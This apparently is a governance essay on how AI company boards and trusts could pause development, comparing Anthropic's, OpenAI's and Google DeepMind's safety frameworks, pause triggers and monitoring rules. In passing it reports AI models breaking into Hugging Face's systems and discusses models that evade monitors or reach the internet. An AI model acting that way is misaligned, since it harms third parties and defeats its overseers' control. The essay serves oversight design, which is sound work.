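The Harvard study *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines what happens when investors provide the money but cannot control how much profit the company gives up for its mission. It calls the people who can override investors "self-appointed mission guardians". Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where such guardians' mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

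When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that the company would have an 11-seat board with nine independent directors. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for one to be removed. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

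The arrangement worked for about 20 years, and disputes mostly stayed private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. The directors did not want the ice cream sold in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders.

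Against the board's wishes, the chief executive whom Unilever had appointed added a sentence to the announcement of the decision, promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". In 2022, before the licensee's contract ran out, Unilever gave him what he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the disputed territories. The directors' decision had led to the opposite of what they wanted, and they sued.

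Unilever's investors also lost money. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that the shares fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and that several states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings. Other things can also move a share price in six months, so the boycott probably does not explain the whole fall. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

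Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors endangered the investors' money, Altman came back, most of the directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

OpenAI fits the pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's. The study assumes that the directors acted at least partly to serve the safety mission, but WilmerHale's outside review found that safety concerns did not lead to the firing. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have kept those researchers if the board had done nothing.

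The Ben & Jerry's case has a competing explanation. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames a structure that leaves a subsidiary with a social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. Fried puts more of the blame on the directors. He and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the "historical social mission" the board was supposed to protect. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes his paper covers.

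Both explanations are consistent with the facts, and a board trying to restrict an AI model could run into either problem. Unilever's investors could argue that Ben & Jerry's directors had gone beyond their job, which would be harder to argue against an AI company's directors who had paused a dangerous model. But Ben & Jerry's directors also depended on a chief executive who answered to someone else, and he changed their decision before the public had read it. Directors who order a pause need to know who will write the instructions to staff and who will check that staff follow them.

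### Letting investors end the trust

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has reduced the danger with what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders end its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They argue that a company can reward directors for making money but has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how well they have done it. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, only the guardians' own judgment stops them from doing something disastrous.

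Fried told Gioino that he expects trustees to use their power to push Anthropic in a certain direction, but to back off if investors really dislike what they are planning. If he is right, investors have less reason to worry about the trust, but the trust is also less reliable in an emergency, because investors might really dislike a long pause.

The shareholder vote would take too long to reverse a two-week pause, but the prospect of a vote could affect the trustees on the first day. A trustee who expected to lose everything over a six-month pause might settle for six weeks, or for a strongly worded letter to the board. Outsiders would see no sign that investors had used their power. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

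*AI Governance*, an essay on the same problem by the investment firm Variant, argues instead that a mission body needs the power to block specific actions, and that this power is worth little if the company can remove the people who hold it. Gioino's headline goes further and describes Anthropic's safety mission as one that "Wall Street can veto".

That description was fairer in June than it is now, because the founders' new votes may be enough to stop investors from ending the trust. Anthropic could further reduce the pressure on trustees by barring votes to end the trust for, say, six months after a safety decision such as a pause. The trustees would then have time to find out whether the decision had been justified, and investors would still be protected against trustees who kept making bad decisions.

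### Whom founder control protects

The founders have enough votes to protect a pause they want. Even if other shareholders had opposed the six-week delay, they could not have elected a new director without the founders' support.

If the directors chosen by the trust wanted a pause and the founders did not, the founders could use the same votes against it. They could keep filling the other three seats even if most shareholders sided with the trust. Founder control therefore reliably shields the founders from shareholders, but it protects safety only as long as the founders want to put safety first, so their record is important.

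Part of that record is good. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company was still fighting a national security designation in court in October. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Management made these choices itself, so they don't show how the founders would respond to directors who wanted to go further.

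The October filing suggests that investors would resist restrictions on AI research. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without AI systems that improve AI, and that it would not slow down alone. A month later it delayed a training run alone. This does not necessarily contradict the filing, because delaying the next model does not stop the current one from doing research. But if the board limited internal deployment for AI research, it would restrict what the company had told investors it needed to survive.

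### Rivals that keep going

Even if investors, suppliers and staff all accepted a pause, the directors would still have to worry about competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into whatever profitable work a guarded company gives up. The public would then face much the same models, built by companies that were unwilling to wait.

A company can pause safely for about as long as its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use when it most needs it.

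A company that paused during a takeoff would lose its lead sooner. Suppose its closest rival is three months behind at the ordinary rate of progress. If the leader pauses while the rival makes three years of ordinary progress per year, the rival catches up in about a month. At ten years of progress per year, the rival catches up in about nine days, and the directors might spend longer than that deciding whether to pause.

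In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. He imagines a company that thinks AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly itself, and about 60 percent if a rival does. Suppose a pause would raise the company's own figure to 85 percent but carry some chance, q, of handing the lead to the rival. The pause improves the overall odds only if

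0.85 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q > 0.80,

which means that q must be below 20 percent. The result depends heavily on the company's opinion of itself. If it thought its rival was just as careful, losing the lead would cost nothing in safety, and any pause that made its own model safer would be worthwhile. Every company has a motive to believe that its rivals are more reckless than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the rival does not learn from the pause or respond to it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that gives rivals a reason to respond. One company would stop its capability research, publish its own definition of what it had stopped, and move staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if the others did not follow. The option to resume limits the company's loss, though Irving concedes that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence,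 and whether a rival has really paused could be very ambiguous.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, no company's board could make the risk that small on its own.

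A board may be able to achieve a smaller aim, such as pausing to fix a specific problem. If a company's model weights are easy to steal, six weeks of security work makes them harder to steal even if a competitor catches up in the meantime. The same applies to fixing a fault that makes a model evade its monitors. The company would resume development in a worse competitive position but with a safer model, and directors could tell staff and investors what they were fixing and how they would know when it was done.

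A pause can also alert governments to a danger they could not otherwise see. Amodei used his announcement to call for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had also improved (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Such a law would bind Anthropic's competitors, which its board cannot do. Governments would probably need months to pass one, so in a fast takeoff the warning would have to come early or lead officials to use powers they already had.

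For either purpose, the company has to stop the right work. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. There is no public evidence of that. But even a real delay in pretraining would do little to slow a software-only takeoff unless the board also restricted what existing models were doing inside the company.

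## Deciding in advance: thresholds, standing committees and delegated powers

Months in advance, a board can set a threshold, authorize a committee or an officer to halt work as soon as a result reaches it, and require the board's own approval before work resumes. Work can then stop within an hour, even if the full board would need two weeks to agree on a pause. Deciding in advance is therefore the strongest reply to the argument that boards are too slow to act in time.

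Requiring the board's approval to resume paused work may matter most, because it changes what happens when directors are absent or undecided. Normally management carries on unless a majority of directors agree to stop it. Under this rule, the work stays on hold until a majority agree to restart it. The rule also gives management a reason to brief the board quickly and fully.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. All three include a threshold for automated AI research, but none provides for an automatic halt that only the board can lift.

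### What the three frameworks require

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | AI can replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | AI outperforms human researchers, or progress runs five times as fast for several months | AI substantially speeds up AI progress; at a higher level, it can replace any AI research team |
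| What must follow | Risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Safeguards during development | A review of the case that the model is safe |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group | Internal review councils |
| Role of the board or trust | Notice after the decision; approval if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | The Safety and Security Committee can require more, including halting a release | None specified for Alphabet's board |
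| Internal deployment | Yes, though the published analysis can come 30 days later | Yes, at the highest risk level | Yes, if it is large-scale |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the most precise threshold. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches it if capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and further acceleration seems likely. The doubling refers to the pace of progress rather than researchers' output, so if an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at twice the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

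By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met this threshold (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Under version 3.4, meeting it doesn't oblige the company to stop anything. Anthropic has to publish reports on its models' risks, and get an outside review if it redacts information that readers would need to judge those risks. It also plans to log and analyze all critical AI development work, but describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

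The policy also includes a stricter standard, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves were all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls to keep even the chief executive from bypassing the rules for using models internally. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

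The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work continues. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, unless the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve it. This gives the trust something close to a veto, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could conclude that the argument about rivals played only a minor part.

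Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, including any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once the company decides that a model belongs in this group, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It could use the model throughout that period. At three years of progress per year, the company would make three months of progress before the analysis was due.

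OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main risk levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and according to Stokel-Walker, Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that the safeguards work.

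Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its AI research thresholds. Those deployments are the right activity to review for a software-only takeoff, but like the other two frameworks, this one leaves the decision with company employees unless the board has separately reserved it for itself.

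### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy once committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor described this as a binary trigger that would stop training above a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. A board member wrote that Anthropic preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

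Anthropic argued that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It now promises to delay development in only two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that meets the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
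- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race, because Anthropic would seldom have a significant lead or strong evidence about every competitor's safety. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in November it used that freedom to delay training its next model. But that freedom doesn't help directors who want a pause that management opposes.

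The changes expanded the trust's role. Under version 3.0, both the trust and the board must approve decisions that rest partly on the comparison with rivals, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. In late April, version 3.2 let the trust order outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and guaranteed it regular briefings. The board must consult the trust before approving changes to the policy itself, but the trust can't block them.

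In April 2025, OpenAI said it might release a model with a critical level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

### How OpenAI's thresholds worked in 2026

That summer, one of OpenAI's triggers was disputed and another worked quickly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI stopped some research after the attack, but it never agreed that the models were Critical, and its framework left that decision to the company.

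A few weeks later, tests of a different model, Astra, showed large gains in coding and hacking. On the night of August 6, after several days of testing, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

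OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model was Critical. If the company had waited for that confirmation, it would have lost 25 days, or about two and a half months of progress at a pace of three years of progress per year. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a much better test for a board than "has shown", at least where the company can undo its first response.

By then OpenAI had also told some of its staff to pause by default. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

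In November OpenAI said that training would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, and that it could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. A company can therefore stop a model much faster than any board can meet. But OpenAI built these rules for security violations, so a model that was just very good at research would not trigger them.

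### A worked example

Suppose a board requires embedded evaluators to estimate each month how fast the company's models improved over the past 90 days, compared with the pace before AI did much of the research. If the evaluators can't rule out a threefold speed-up, the company must limit what its newest models do internally. The board then votes within 72 hours.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
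| Hour 0 | The evaluators estimate that progress is 3.2 times as fast and tell directors and management at the same moment |
| Hour 1 | A designated officer removes the newest models' access to training code and cuts the computing power they use for AI research to a tenth |
| Hour 24 | Management sends the directors a written response |
| Hour 48 | The evaluators rerun the tests and report the results |
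| Hour 72 | The non-executive directors vote on whether to keep, change or lift the limit |

If the vote fails, the limit stays. The public can still use the company's products, and safety projects the board approved earlier can continue. If the full board might not be able to meet in time, it can give the vote to a committee of non-executive directors, which also prevents a chief executive from breaking a tie in favor of restarting.

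At three times the ordinary pace, a company makes nine days' worth of progress in 72 hours, and about six weeks' worth in the 15 days a special board meeting might need. Here it would make less than nine days' worth in the 72 hours, because the limit starts in the first hour.

A 90-day average is a poor measure because it reacts slowly. If progress suddenly rose to six times the ordinary pace, the average would take 36 days to reach three times the ordinary pace. By then the company would have made about seven months' worth of ordinary progress, and it might have to wait up to another month for the next test. A shorter period would catch the jump sooner but produce more false alarms.

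Some thresholds can't be measured well. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its automated research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. A rule that required a limit if METR could not rule out a doubling would have taken effect, but a rule that required every method to show a doubling would not. The board should therefore choose the method along with the threshold, and decide in advance that the limit stays in place while anyone disputes the result.

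A chief executive could seek an exception by saying that one training run is too expensive to interrupt, or that a model is doing safety research. The safety claim would be hard to judge, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better AI researcher. Staff could also move their projects to the previous model, which might be nearly as capable. The board could prevent most of these problems by capping AI research across all recent models and ending any exception after 24 hours unless non-executive directors renew it. The evaluators would need the company's computing records to check whether staff were complying.

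### Objections

**Thresholds go out of date.** In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also moved comprehensive assessments from every three months to every six because teams were rushing. At three years of progress per year, a six-month gap between assessments would span a year and a half of progress.

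A threshold can also be too high from the start. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI would wait too long by requiring progress to stay five times as fast for several months. Seven months at that pace would bring about three years of progress. It proposes halting when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as evaluated by an independent body. But METR's tests were already near their limit at 16 hours. Two months of work is more than 20 times as long, so someone would first have to build a test with longer tasks.

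A board can reduce this problem by giving each threshold an expiry date, so that neglect leads to more caution instead of less. If the directors haven't renewed the threshold by that date, a stricter default applies, such as a limit on every new model until they choose a new threshold.

The most serious objection is that the board can rewrite its own rule, and Anthropic's history supports this. The company dropped its pledge to pause about nine months before it announced its six-week delay, and by then it had met its automated research threshold. It had also revised that threshold twice. An April edit clarified that progress, not productivity, had to double. A July edit excluded cases where AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Both clarifications made the threshold harder to meet, but Anthropic still declared that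 it had met it, which counts against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid doing so.

A board can't make its rules permanent, but it can make them slow to weaken, for example by letting stricter rules take effect at once and delaying looser ones by 90 days. At Anthropic, the board could agree to seek the trust's consent, not just its advice, before weakening the policy. A company could go further and put the rule in its charter, which generally can't be changed without a shareholder vote. That would protect against directors who lose their nerve, but it would make a badly designed rule hard to fix during a takeoff. The best compromise seems to be a short charter provision that limits how the board may change the rule, with the technical details in a separate policy.

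**False alarms reduce trust, but they would take little time from research.** If the monthly test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the company would have about a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year. It would average 0.6 false alarms a year, and if each restricted research for three days, it would lose less than two days of unrestricted research. With a 30 percent chance each month, it would lose about 11 days.

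The effect of false alarms on people is harder to calculate. After four of them, directors might approve a restart without reading the evidence, and staff might stop taking the rule seriously. If alarms came too often, the board could raise the threshold, but only at a scheduled review and not while a limit was in force.

**Automatic halts can be costly.** OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused a major form of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold for longer. During a halt, Anthropic would still owe about $200 million a day under its spending commitments.

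The limit in the worked example would harm the company much less than a full shutdown, because customers could still use its models and staff could still work on safety. Three days is also short compared with the gap between American AI companies, which is usually a few months. The harm could become severe if the directors kept the limit for months, but they would be making that choice themselves, with better evidence than they had in the first hour.

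### Laws that bind companies to their frameworks

A company's safety commitment is harder to drop quietly if breaking it is illegal. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification for any material change. The framework must also cover risks from internal use. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

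None of these laws requires a board to adopt a trigger, and a company can comply with them using a weaker document than its best-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance in May. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break one of its more ambitious promises without clearly breaking the law, although regulators might object if it had misled the public.

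California's penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, or about seven minutes of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year. The law would help a board more by giving directors an argument. If they put the trigger in the company's legal framework, the company's lawyers would have to tell a chief executive who wanted to ignore it that doing so was illegal. Shareholders would also have a stronger case against directors who let the chief executive ignore it.

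### Pacing the Frontier

None of this binds competitors in other states or countries, and Anthropic dropped its pledge for that reason. "Pacing the Frontier" began as an open letter by AI company employees in July 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

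In September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where coordination might be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own and has begun working with embedded evaluators.

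That step would help a board even if the others failed, because the evaluators could run the monthly test and tell directors the result directly. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Banks can't remove those supervisors, but Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. Amodei's proposed law would make their access mandatory.

Amodei's November essay added a limit on internal deployment that doesn't depend on measuring a research speed-up. He proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version for any new model that advances the frontier. Management could still decide that a series of small updates doesn't count as a new model, and much of the progress in a fast takeoff might come from such updates.

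Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if companies applied it to every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait would delay automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place throughout a takeoff. In the same model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they support restricting internal use first.

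Lifland would go further and limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He prefers this to blocking models until developers make them safe enough, an approach that requires regulators to judge both capabilities and safety. A board could also set a computing limit for its own company, and checking compliance would require records of computing use rather than a disputed test.

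Waiting periods would also give boards more time to act. Anthropic's 14-day wait would probably be enough for a standing committee to reach a binding decision, and almost enough for a full board. A 60-day wait might be long enough even for the trust to replace directors who refused to act. But the directors and trustees would need to hear about the new model on the first day of the wait, and Anthropic has not said publicly that they will.
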